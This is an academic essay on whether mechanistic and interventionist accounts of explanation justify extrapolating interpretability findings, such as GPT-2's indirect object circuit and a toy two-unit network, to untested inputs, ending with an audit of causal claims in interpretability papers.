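According to Woodward, an acceptable model of a mechanism must describe an organised set of parts and give, for each part, a generalization that is invariant under interventions. It must also be possible, at least in principle, to change the generalization for one part without changing those for the other parts, a property he calls modularity. The model must also let us work out how the overall output would vary if we changed a part or its input.

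His simplest example is a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls it down and friction resists, and the acceleration is:

a = g sin θ − μg cos θ

Here g is the strength of gravity, θ is the angle of the slope and μ measures how rough the surfaces are. With g = 9.8, a slope of 30 degrees and μ = 0.2, the acceleration is about 3.2 metres per second squared. Greasing the slope lowers μ without changing g, so if μ falls to 0.1 the acceleration rises to about 4.1. Moving the slope to the moon reduces g to about 1.6. The block then presses on the slope with less force, but friction is still μ times that force.

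Modularity lets us predict what happens when both changes occur together. Someone who has tested grease on earth and an ungreased slope on the moon can work out, without testing it, that a greased block on the moon would accelerate at about 0.7. A table of accelerations measured on earth would not give that answer. So modularity supports some extrapolation to new combinations of changes, provided that the rule for each part still holds there. If the grease froze on the moon, the prediction would be wrong.

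Biologists tested the lactose mechanism in a similar way. A mutant strain that cannot make the repressor produces the enzymes whether or not lactose is present. If lactose switched the genes on directly, the mutant would need lactose to make the enzymes, as normal bacteria do. In another experiment, bacteria with broken copies of both the repressor gene and the gene for one of the enzymes received DNA with working copies of both. They made the enzyme for a while and then stopped, evidently because enough repressor had built up to block the gene.

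Woodward doubts that psychology usually meets this standard. Psychologists often draw the mind as connected boxes, but they rarely have convincing evidence that the boxes can change separately. Circuit diagrams come closer in one respect, because an experimenter can replace the function of any head without changing the functions of the others. But the diagram also gives each head a role, such as "attends to Mary and raises her score", and these descriptions have to stay true when something else changes. Some do not. For example, the Backup Name Mover Heads "contribute little" only until someone ablates the Name Mover Heads.

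### Can an experimenter intervene on the whole?

Craver's test uses Woodward's notion of an intervention. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that the half of the test that involves changing the whole cannot work. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Cells at the leaf joints release potassium, the pressure inside them drops, and their tissue collapses. To show that the potassium release is part of the folding, an experimenter has to intervene on the folding and see whether the potassium release changes.

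Under M3, an intervention on the folding must not affect the potassium except through the folding. But the folding consists of what the cells do, so it cannot change unless something in the cells changes too. Touching the leaf is therefore a cause of both. There seem to be only three ways to arrange the causes:

- the touch causes the folding, which causes the release of potassium;
- the touch causes the release of potassium, which causes the folding;
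- the touch causes both separately.

In the first two, a whole and its part cause one another's behaviour, which most mechanists think makes no sense. As David Lewis put it, speaking a sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half. The third violates M3. Baumgartner and Gebharter read Craver's test as both necessary and sufficient for being a working part. On that reading nothing would be a working part, because no experiment could meet the condition.

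There are ways to avoid the contradiction, but each has a drawback. Bert Leuridan accepts that parts and wholes cause each other, which implies instantaneous causal loops. In 2011 Woodward loosened his definition of an intervention to allow for variables that cannot vary separately. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that the test would then make the folding and the potassium causes of each other. They would require effects to come later than their causes, which removes the contradiction. However, the test alone then gives no evidence that something is a working part, since every experiment on the whole is also an experiment on its parts. They therefore propose using the coupling between whole and parts as evidence. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, summarise this as the view that constitution best explains why nobody can break the link between a mechanism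 and its components.

Craver and colleagues agree that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, and they deny that scientists ever do. A tap on the worm's head intervenes on the input to a process. The input causes the neuron ALML to fire, and the firing helps cause the output, backward movement. Craver and colleagues therefore restate the test as three ordinary causal experiments. An experimenter can give the input while blocking the neuron to see whether the output changes, stimulate the neuron directly and watch for the output, or give the input and check that the neuron fires when the output occurs. Together these experiments show that the firing lies causally between the input and the output, which they think is what it means to be a working part.

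They also require the experiments to match, meaning that the activity the experimenter produces must be of the same kind as the activity the input produces, and in an overlapping range. For example, extreme stimulation of the neuron ALML can kill it, but brushing the worm's head makes it fire faster and never kills it. They admit that this requirement is still vague.

The reply also suits experiments on networks, where inputs and outputs are easy to identify. For the S-Inhibition Heads, the input is a prompt with a repeated name and the output is the logit difference. Wang and colleagues' patching counts as blocking the heads, and their inversion of the whole group's signals comes close to stimulating them. The matching requirement favours their method over setting a head to zero, because the head does produce the copied activation when the model reads another prompt. But Craver and colleagues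 note that a process can branch, rejoin and contain redundant routes. A head that lies between input and output on one kind of prompt may not do so on another.

### Causes before and parts within

Woodward and Michael Rescorla, both interventionists, have argued that mechanists must deny that the ideal gas law explains anything, because it does not mention molecules. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) reply that this confuses etiological explanations, which cite the causes that came before an event, with constitutive explanations, which cite the parts and activities that make up a phenomenon.

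If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the gas law helps to explain why it popped. Mechanists such as Craver can accept this because they use Woodward's account of causal relevance themselves. But the gas law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated. It only states that fact more precisely, like saying that a sleeping pill works because it has the power to cause sleep. To explain the expansion, we have to describe the molecules.

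The same division applies to GPT-2 small. The rule "give the name that appears only once" can help explain why the model answered "Mary", if changing which name repeats would have changed the answer. The circuit is an attempt to explain why the model follows the rule, which the rule itself cannot explain.

Siegel and Craver also argue that interventionists need the mechanists' help, because we can't tell from the results of interventions alone which of them reveal a working part of a mechanism. Suppose a brain region becomes active when people complete a memory, removing it stops them from doing so, and stimulating it brings memories back. All three could be true of a region that plays no part in the mechanism. It might be active only because it lies downstream of the regions responsible, the surgery might have caused swelling in neighbouring regions, and the stimulation might have spread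 to them.

Siegel and Craver say that Machamer and some other mechanists also contributed to the hostility by describing Woodward's counterfactuals as mere input-output relations. Other mechanists have built Woodward's ideas into their definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* quotes one by Stuart Glennan, in which the parts of a mechanism interact according to "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations".

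Woodward suggested to Siegel and Craver that facts about a mechanism are among the conditions that must hold for a generalization about the whole to be true. Siegel and Craver agree, but add that there are many more such conditions than parts of the mechanism. For example, a neuron's response to a signal depends on the corkscrew-shaped part of its sodium channels, but also on the temperature, which is not part of the mechanism.

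## Does either account imply that an explanation holds for untested inputs?

Biologists know that temperature affects how a neuron responds, so they can keep it steady or vary it on purpose. But a condition nobody has thought of may happen to stay the same through every experiment. The explanation then passes all its tests, although it depends on a condition it does not mention. This can happen even in a neural network small enough to work out by hand.

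### A network with two hidden units

The network takes in a number x and computes an output y:

h1 = max(0, x)

h2 = max(0, x − 10)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Here max(0, x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Many real networks use this function. The hidden units h1 and h2 are in the same layer, so changing one has no effect on the other.

Suppose researchers have run this network only on inputs from 0 to 10. On all of them h2 is 0 and h1 equals x, so the output equals the input, and the obvious behavioural fit is y = x. To find a circuit, they ablate each unit in turn. Setting h1 to 0 makes the output 0. Replacing h2 with 0, its average or its value on another tested input changes nothing, because all of these are 0. They conclude that y = h1 and that h2 plays no part. Their circuit reproduces the network's output exactly on every tested input, whereas the indirect object circuit retained only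 87% of GPT-2 small's performance.

The researchers then test the rule y = h1 by intervening on h1. With x at 5, they set h1 to 8 and the output is 8. They set h1 to 15, higher than it has ever been, and the output is 15. The rule holds for every value they choose, so it is invariant under every intervention on h1.

For an input of 15, h1 is 15 and h2 is 5, so the output is 15 − 2·5 = 5. But the circuit and the behavioural fit both predict 15.

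| Input x | h1 | h2 | Output y | Prediction from y = x | Prediction from y = h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

In the earlier test h1 was also 15, but x was 5, so h2 was 0. An input of 15 changes both units. A change to h1 counts as an intervention only if it does not alter the other causes of y, and h2 is one of them. The test on h1 was a good experiment by Woodward's standards because it left h2 unchanged, but this also meant it could not show what happens when an input changes both units.

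The rule y = h1 does not mention h2, but it is true only while h2 is 0, so h2 = 0 is a background condition. Woodward observes that well-established laws can fail in a similar way. Newton's law of gravitation is an excellent approximation for slow bodies in weak gravitational fields. Like h2 in the toy network's rule, velocity does not appear in the law, but the law fails when velocity is no longer small compared with the speed of light.

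Reading all the weights gives the right answer, because the equation y = h1 − 2·h2 includes h2 as a variable. Hitchcock and Woodward describe the same kind of improvement in genetics. The Hardy–Weinberg law predicts how common each pair of gene variants will be in the next generation from how common the single variants are in this one. It holds only if there is no migration or mutation, mating is random and no variant gives a reproductive advantage. Population geneticists have more complex equations that include these conditions as variables.

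The researchers could have found the problem earlier by setting h2 to 5 while x is 5, which makes the output fall to −5. But Craver and colleagues require the activity an experimenter produces to match what ordinary inputs produce, and h2 is 0 for every input from 0 to 10. Their requirement would therefore exclude the only kind of intervention that shows how h2 affects the output. Even that intervention would not show which inputs make h2 positive.

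### What Woodward and the mechanists claim

The toy network is consistent with Woodward's account, since the rule y = h1 holds under some interventions. Woodward calls the extent of a generalization's domain of invariance "a separate empirical question". So y = h1 can explain the outputs for inputs from 0 to 10 without explaining the output for 15.

Ordinary experiments have the same limitation. Weinberger (2015), in *Causal Inference Across Populations*, imagines a woman who says she can taste whether the bartender poured the gin or the tonic first. She is right about 95 of 100 drinks, which is very good evidence that the pouring order affects her verdict. But she could get this result and still lose the ability entirely if the room were a few degrees warmer.

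To use y = h1 for an input of 15, we need to know that 15 is in the rule's domain. The simplest way to find out is to run the network on 15, but then we have the output and no longer need the rule to predict it.

Hitchcock and Woodward require an explanatory generalization to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, but they don't say how large the neighbourhood has to be, so the requirement guarantees no particular amount of extrapolation. At x = 5, the rule y = x holds for changes of up to 5 in either direction. At x = 9.9 it holds for an increase of only 0.1, and at 10 for no increase. Nobody could discover this limit from the outputs for inputs up to 10, because the rule is right for all of them.

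The mechanist account doesn't imply extrapolation either. Machamer and colleagues call a mechanism regular when it works in the same way under the same conditions. "h2 = 0" could be one of the set-up conditions, but a researcher who saw that ablating h2 changed nothing would have no reason to list it. In Craver's test, whether something is a working part depends on which conditions matter to the request for explanation. If the request is about inputs from 0 to 10, the path from x through h1 to y is the right mechanism, and h2 is not a working part of it.

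Some predictions about untested inputs are much safer than others. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, points out that "extrapolation" can mean generalizing from a sample to the larger population it came from, or to populations that nobody studied. If the researchers tried a thousand inputs chosen at random between 0 and 10, they would have good statistical grounds for a prediction about 6.35, even if they never tried it. Similarly, 100,000 prompts from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates strongly support a prediction about the next prompt from those templates. Neither prediction needs a circuit, which is supposed to help with inputs such as 15 or a prompt in French, where the sample gives no such grounds.

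### The weights stay the same

The toy network's three equations are correct for 15 and for every other input, because an input changes the activations but not the weights. This does seem to favour extrapolation. Few of the systems that philosophers of science discuss have equations that hold so reliably.

The philosopher Daniel Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. Trott, a language-model researcher, recounts the case in the review *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. The project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first most villagers were better off. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant again, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers, and poor villagers lost wages. The landowners also had less need to secure labour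 with feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies, so these customs declined. An account of the village economy that was correct before the project would have been wrong afterward, because the project changed the relationships the account described. Steel calls this a structure-altering intervention.

A new prompt does not change a network's structure in this sense. Further training can change it, and then even the full equations for the old network no longer describe the new one. But as long as the weights stay the same, a circuit explanation that fails on a new input must fail because it leaves something out.

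An explanation of the toy network can omit a component, as the researchers did with h2, or simplify what a component does, for example by saying that h1 copies the input. That is true from 0 to 10 but false for −3, where h1 is 0. An explanation that keeps the real equation for h1 correctly predicts an output of 0 for −3, while the behavioural fit predicts −3. So the circuit extrapolates better than the behavioural fit below the tested range but no better above it, because h2 has the same value below 0 as it had in all the tests, but a different value above 10.

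The account of the indirect object circuit omits 118 heads and gives only short descriptions of what the others do, such as attending to a name. Both kinds of omission matter because, on a new kind of prompt, an omitted head might become important, or a head in the circuit might attend to something other than a name.

A more cautious claim about the toy network, that h1 adds its own value to the output, is true for every input. For an input of 15, h1 adds 15 but h2 subtracts 10, so the further claim that nothing else affects the output is false. Weinberger similarly distinguishes a cause's total effect from its effect along one path. In a well-known example, birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis through a chemical they produce in the blood, but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. The total effect depends on which path is stronger, so it may differ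 between two groups of women even if the effect through the chemical is the same in both. Weinberger therefore argues that measuring the effect along a single path can help with extrapolation even when the other paths are unknown.

This gives circuit researchers a reason to report how much each component contributes as well as how well the whole circuit reproduces the output. But in the toy network the two contributions add up, while in real systems they often interact. Weinberger considers why people leaving prison might reoffend less if they have jobs. A job gives them more money and less free time. More money might keep someone with little free time out of trouble, but help someone with a lot of free time to buy drugs. The effect of money would then depend on how much free time the person has. In GPT-2 small, the contribution of the Backup Name Mover Heads likewise depends on whether the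 Name Mover Heads are working.

### Steel's case for extrapolating from mechanisms

Steel still thinks that knowledge of mechanisms can justify extrapolation, even between systems that differ. He starts from medicine, where researchers often study animals because they cannot do the same experiment on people. The easiest policy, which he calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think it doesn't. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where we know least, because we don't know of any differences. Under simple induction, a researcher who had tested a circuit on only one template would have very few reasons to doubt that it extrapolates.

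A better policy is to check that the relevant mechanisms are the same in the animal and in people. But if we already knew the human mechanism well enough to compare them, we would not need the animal. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. He answers that researchers can often use partial information about people to show that an animal is a good model, by a method he calls comparative process tracing.

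His main example is aflatoxins, compounds that moulds produce. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. People exposed to them had higher rates of liver cancer, but many of those people also had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Giving aflatoxins to volunteers would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process them. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the compounds very effectively, but rats and people did not. In rat liver cells, the compounds then bound to DNA and led to a particular kind of mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was a better model for people than the mouse.

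Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why the method does not require knowing the whole human mechanism. Suppose exposure leads to cancer through five intermediate stages, and every effect of exposure has to pass through the last one. If exposure changes that last stage in people as it does in rats, differences at the earlier stages cannot have stopped the effect, so researchers don't have to examine those stages. The method therefore works best when there is a bottleneck close to the outcome. Khosrowi notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether the method avoided the circle even for aflatoxins.

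Steel also proves what he calls an extrapolation theorem. As Russo reports it, if a factor promotes an outcome in the animals, and its different routes to the outcome do not have opposing effects, then it also promotes the outcome in people, provided that at least some of them have an undisrupted mechanism. The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Trott notes that comparing stages can sometimes give a hint of the size. Human cells in the laboratory had more aflatoxin bound to their DNA than cells in living rats, so the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in people. But a sceptic would first want to see rat cells tested under the same laboratory conditions.

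A researcher could defend a circuit in the same way, by checking a few critical stages on the new inputs. The toy network shows what might go wrong. Its h1 route raises the output and its h2 route lowers it. From 0 to 10 only the h1 route is active, so the condition in Steel's theorem seems to hold. Above 10, adding 1 to x adds 1 to the output through h1 and subtracts 2 through h2, so the output falls instead of rising. The inference is safe only if the new inputs do not activate an opposing route, and tests on the old inputs cannot establish that.

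The toy network also has no bottleneck before the output, because h1 and h2 both feed directly into y. Similarly, each head in a transformer adds its result to a running total, from which the model computes its final scores, so information can reach the output without passing through the Name Mover Heads. If those heads attended to the right name in French prompts, that would be useful evidence for the circuit, but it would not show that the other heads had no effect on the answer.

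### A new input to the same network

The extrapolator's circle arises because researchers have limited access to the system they want to know about. With a neural network, we can usually enter a particular input, record every activation and repeat the run as often as we like. We can therefore find the toy network's output for 15 without a circuit. Extrapolation is useful for inputs we do not have yet, such as the prompts users will send next year, or for sets of inputs too large to run. The circle returns in these cases, because we cannot check that the circuit is at work on a prompt we don't have.

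Khosrowi separates attributive extrapolation, which means inferring what caused an effect that has already occurred, from predictive extrapolation, which means inferring what an untried intervention will do. The aflatoxin case was attributive, since people had already been exposed and some had developed cancer. An engineer who wants to know whether a certain circuit produced a strange output is in a similar position, and can trace the activations. Whether the circuit will still govern the model's answers after release is a predictive question.

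Khosrowi argues that in predictive cases, statistics about the target may be no help at all. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region because people hung them properly, but in some places people use them as fishing nets instead. Before anyone distributes nets in a new region, data from that region can't show what share of them people would hang, because nobody there has one. The toy network has the same problem. Since h2 is 0 on every input from 0 to 10, no record of the network's activity on those inputs can show how h2 affects the output.

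Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the mechanism separately, for example by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes or asking residents how they would use the nets. This is much easier in the toy network. In its second equation, h2 is positive only when x is more than 10, so y = h1 holds up to 10 and fails above it. We can find exactly where the rule holds without running any new inputs, but only by examining the unit that the circuit leaves out. In GPT-2 small, the omitted parts include 118 heads, and what most of them do depends on the layers before them, so we can't get such a limit from a single equation.

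### Transportability

Sometimes the new inputs are only a different mixture of types that researchers have already tested. Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl have worked on when a causal result from one population also applies to another, a question they call transportability. Weinberger describes their work as graphical methods for answering it, given assumptions about how the populations differ. In a simple case the answer is:

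P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x), z)·P*(z)

P stands for probabilities in the studied population, and P* for probabilities in the target population. The expression do(x) means that an intervention sets a variable to the value x. The variable z divides both populations into types. The formula multiplies the original experiment's result for each type by how common that type is in the target, then adds up the products. It assumes that the intervention has the same effect on a given type in both populations.

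Suppose a model answers a set of prompts correctly, but after researchers ablate one of its heads, it gets 90% of type A prompts and 10% of type B prompts wrong. If 90% of the test prompts are type A and the rest are type B, the ablation's average effect is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In a new set with 20% type A and 80% type B, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The head matters as much as before for each type, and only the mixture has changed, but someone who compared only the averages might conclude that the circuit had failed on the new prompts.

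Khosrowi discusses a similar method in economics. If smaller classes help pupils more when their teachers are better, an economist can predict the effect of smaller classes in a new region by adjusting for teacher quality there. But the same factor can also work differently in different regions. Extra lessons might make schooling more effective in one region, but less effective in another where pupils who need them are mocked and lose confidence. Adjusting for how many pupils take extra lessons would then make the prediction worse. To rule this out, the economist may need to know so much about the new region that the original study becomes unnecessary.

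Fixed weights remove part of this difficulty, because ablating a head in the same way has the same effect on a given prompt, whichever set the prompt belongs to. If z is the exact prompt, the formula's assumption is true, but researchers need a measured effect for every prompt in the new set. If z is a broad type, they have the measurements, but each one is an average over particular prompts. For example, the 0.9 for type A might come from 80% short prompts with an effect of 1 and 20% long prompts with an effect of 0.5. If only 20% of the type A prompts in the new set are short, the effect for type A drops to 0.6. The overall effect is then 0.20, rather than the 0.26 given by the formula.

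If nobody has tested a type, there is no measured effect to put into the formula. Suppose the new set is 14% type A, 56% type B and 30% a new type, C. Types A and B together contribute 0.18, and type C could contribute anything from 0 to 0.3. The overall effect could therefore be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.48, and further tests on types A and B would not narrow that range. In the toy network, inputs above 10 are an untested type.

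Joshi and colleagues, who recommend transportability to interpretability researchers, consider a case where changing an activation changes how often a language model refuses harmful requests. Researchers who find this can claim an effect on refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that the effect extends to new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

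## What do interpretability researchers take from these accounts?

To predict how a model will respond to a new kind of jailbreak, researchers need some reason to expect a tested effect to carry over. Writers on interpretability often cite Woodward, Machamer or Craver, but usually for names for the parts of a network, a procedure for finding them or a standard for judging the result, rather than for such a reason. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), by the philosopher Rabiza (2026), also uses Woodward's ideas to argue that mechanistic explanations hold across inputs.

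### Names for the parts and a way of finding them

Rabiza describes a growing agreement among philosophers, including Kästner and Crook (2024) and Millière and Buckner (2025), that explanations of AI systems should look beyond correlations between inputs and outputs and pay more attention to interventions. He cites Millière and Buckner for their overview of methods for intervening on networks. Kästner and Crook compare complex AI systems to organisms and want researchers to study how the parts work together. Williams and colleagues credit them with the view that interpretability is a search for what philosophers call mechanistic explanations, and that this search takes a coordinated programme of experiments. Going by these descriptions, both pairs take a method of discovery from philosophy, and Kästner and Crook also take the idea of a mechanism.

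Rabiza takes his vocabulary from Machamer and colleagues. In an image classifier, the entities include neurons, layers and circuits, and the activities are the operations they perform. The set-up conditions include the image and the weights, and the mechanism finishes when the network assigns a probability to each category. His procedure comes from the philosopher William Bechtel and his co-authors. Researchers divide the system into parts and operations (decomposition), work out which part does what (localisation) and, if they can, rebuild the behaviour from what they have learned (recomposition).

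In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied part of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They sorted the neurons in its first five layers into families and traced the weights between them. Neurons that respond to simple striped patterns feed neurons that respond to lines and rough curves, and these feed the curve detectors. The team then took a blank network, set its weights by hand to copy this arrangement, and gave both networks the same artificial images. The handmade detectors responded much as the trained ones did. A description that left out something important would probably not have produced a working copy, so this is better evidence than most ablations provide, but only for the kinds of images the team used.

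Some mechanists would object that a neural network is not a mechanism. Craver wants a complete explanation to specify every relevant part, but a network is a mathematical description, and its neurons are usually not physical objects. Rabiza replies that descriptions of networks are mechanism sketches that deliberately leave out the hardware, and that what matters is the job each component does. He seems right about the hardware, since the same weights give nearly the same outputs on any machine that does the arithmetic properly. Omitting 118 heads from the indirect object circuit is more serious, because what those heads do can change with the prompt.

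### An argument that mechanisms generalise

According to Rabiza, mechanistic explanations naturally cover a range of cases "by identifying rules and dependencies that generalize across inputs and architectures". He bases the claim about inputs on Buijsman (2022), who wants an explanation of an AI system's decision to cover a range of cases and, following Woodward, to show how the decision would have differed in other circumstances.

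Woodward requires an explanatory generalization to hold over some range of changes, but finding a component by decomposition and localisation does not show that a proposed explanation meets this requirement. The toy network's rule y = h1 came from this kind of search and holds however we set h1, but it gives the wrong output for an input of 15. Buijsman's requirement would give us a reason to trust the rule at 15 only if we already knew that the rule met the requirement there.

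Rabiza does have some evidence of generalization. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that finds sparse features, to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. One responds to DNA sequences and another to legal language. Rabiza reports that features of this kind have carried over to a range of models. But this is not evidence of how one model's features behave on unusual inputs.

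Later in the same chapter, he lists unexpected input distributions as one of the things his strategy typically does not capture. The two passages are easiest to reconcile if by "inputs" he means inputs roughly like those researchers have studied. For those, a random sample is enough, and researchers don't need to know the mechanism.

### Standards for a good explanation

Williams and colleagues cite Machamer and Craver for the notion of a mechanistic explanation, and Woodward for the idea that such an explanation shows how to change or control the phenomenon. They use these ideas to argue against the search for one true way of dividing up a network. Changing the settings of a sparse autoencoder can change how many features researchers find, and they have no principled way to choose between the results. This is a problem if the network has one correct set of parts, but biologists study mechanisms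 at the level of molecules, cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these levels is the one correct level. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports "causal understanding, prediction, and intervention" for the purpose at hand.

Supporting good predictions is therefore one mark of a good division, and researchers have to test whether a given division does so. In one of their examples, philosophical criticism encouraged such tests. In 2023, two groups reported that they could tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and one group described this as extracting the model's beliefs. Two philosophers pointed out that the methods had trouble generalising, and argued that information inside a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark (2024) then built new datasets to address the trouble with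 generalising, and intervened on the activations to address whether the model used the information.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use philosophy to say what belongs in the field. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

- It explains the network itself, not the whole product built around it.
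- It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- It identifies the causal process that produces the behaviour.
- It is possible to show that it is false.

They cite Woodward, Wesley Salmon and David Lewis for the third condition, and add that the explanation should follow an unbroken chain from cause to effect. That requirement does not come from Woodward, since on Woodward's account Haavelmo's gas pedal can explain a car's speed even if nobody knows about the engine.

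They also propose a stricter test than the faithfulness score that Wang and colleagues used for the indirect object circuit, which compares only outputs. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to a model over a set of inputs D if the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the model's activations for inputs in D. For inputs from 0 to 10, the claim that the toy network doubles its input and then halves it gives the right outputs but the wrong activations, because h1 is x, not 2x. The new test would catch this mistake. But it would not catch the claim that h1 is x and h2 is always 0, which is right at every layer for those inputs. A good score on D therefore does not show that an explanation holds outside D.

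Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to a claim about prediction when they link explanation to compression. Following the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, they hold that we understand a set of observations if we have a shorter description from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. They write that explanations communicate "understanding which generalises". But a short description of past observations can be wrong about later ones. For example, the rule y = x is very short and fits every output from 0 to 10, but it may fail outside that range.

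People mostly use systems in which a model calls tools, works with other models or has its text selected by other software. Interpretability researchers also acknowledge that an explanation of the network alone may not predict what such a system does, even on familiar prompts.

### Three levels of evidence

Joshi and colleagues cite Machamer and Woodward for the point that a claim about a mechanism is a claim about causes. They argue that researchers who set out to reverse-engineer networks committed themselves to making causal claims, and so should meet the standards of causal inference. Their main tool is Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

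Their main example is the refusal of harmful requests, which they follow through all three levels.

| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Someone can read refusal off this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
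| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal on that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Another of their examples shows how association can mislead. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, can label parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy in text that the language model BERT reads, and people often conclude that BERT encodes parts of speech. But Hewitt and Liang (2019) found that similar probes can also learn labels assigned at random, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that the probes relied on, and BERT predicted words almost as well as before, so it apparently made little use of that information.

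Joshi and colleagues consider the counterfactual level the hardest to reach. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we want to know what it would have answered if layer 5 had had its activation from "The Colosseum is in". They say that patching the activation is not enough, because we also need to infer what else determined that particular run and hold it fixed. This seems too strict for a network whose input determines every activation. In the toy network, we need only the three equations to work out that the output would have been 8 if h1 had been 8 when x was 5. One of the open questions they list is when patching a transformer amounts to a counterfactual test. Their caution makes more sense for questions about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had taken a harmful request for a harmless one, because it is not clear which activations should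 be different.

None of the ladder's three levels supports a claim about untested prompts. Researchers learn more about what causes refusal by intervening on activations than by only observing them, but they may use the same prompts for both. Even a perfect answer to a counterfactual question is about a single run. The ladder therefore helps researchers judge how strong a causal claim is, but they need a separate argument about which inputs the claim covers.

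### Stating what a result measures

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating (the estimand) and which class of interventions their claim covers. A probe's accuracy and the effect of changing an activation are different quantities, so a paper that reports the first should not draw conclusions about the second. For a head in the indirect object circuit, the quantity might be the average fall in the logit difference over prompts from the 15 templates, and the interventions might replace the head's activation with its value from a three-name prompt. Stated this way, the claim clearly does not cover French prompts or other ways of changing the head.

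They turn this advice into a checklist. Researchers state which level their method reaches and which level their claim needs, which alternative explanations remain, and what they varied to test the result, such as templates or types of ablation. The last item is where the result applies "and not beyond". In the sample answer, a finding about subject–verb agreement in English holds for GPT-2 small, but not for other languages, larger models or different tasks. Researchers who follow the checklist would have to state which part of a circuit's domain of invariance they tested, although the true domain might be larger.

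Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to ask whether the evidence they have can settle the question, which is the problem of identifiability. Suppose that in every text a team uses, the cheerful passages are about holidays and the gloomy ones are about illness. The team finds a direction in the activations that separates them and labels it "sentiment". It could just as well be a direction for topic, and the team cannot tell which from these texts. If it is for topic, it will misclassify a cheerful passage about illness. The team can address this by adding texts in which mood and topic vary separately. Once the team recognizes that it has assumed the direction tracks mood rather than topic, it knows which new inputs are risky before anyone uses the model on them. This is the most promising part of the proposal for extrapolation, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that whether their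 framework predicts failures in advance still has to be tested.

### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues also checked whether the wording of interpretability papers matches the evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, without formally stratifying the sample. Under human oversight, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper and gave each claim two scores from 1 to 3. The first was for the level the method could reach, with 1 for probing and 2 for activation patching. The second was for the level the wording suggested, with 1 for "correlates with", 2 for "mediates", and 3 for "encodes" or "the circuit". If the wording scored higher than the method, the difference was the gap.

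They left out one claim because it rested on conceptual analysis. Of the other 185, 99 had a gap (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. It was about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain it. Papers on finding circuits had the highest average rate, at 64%, and papers on practical applications had the lowest, at 35%.

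To test the scores, they had seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, classify every claim using the same instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had decided beforehand that alpha should exceed 0.6 for both the method and wording scores.

| What the models judged | Krippendorff's alpha | Claims on which all seven agreed |
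|---|---|---|
| Level of the method | 0.66 | 69.9% |
| Level of the wording | 0.56 | 34.4% |
| Size of the gap | 0.56 | 41.4% |
| Confidence in the judgement | 0.11 | 5.9% |

Only the score for the method passed. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for one model to 65.6% for another, and averaged about 51% over the seven. Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9% of claims when it worked from the fixed instructions, compared with 53.5% in the original session. "Roughly half" fairly describes the average, but the share depends heavily on which model did the scoring. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Joshi and colleagues give no figure for agreement between the models and human readers, and they warn that the models may share biases from having learned from much of the same literature.

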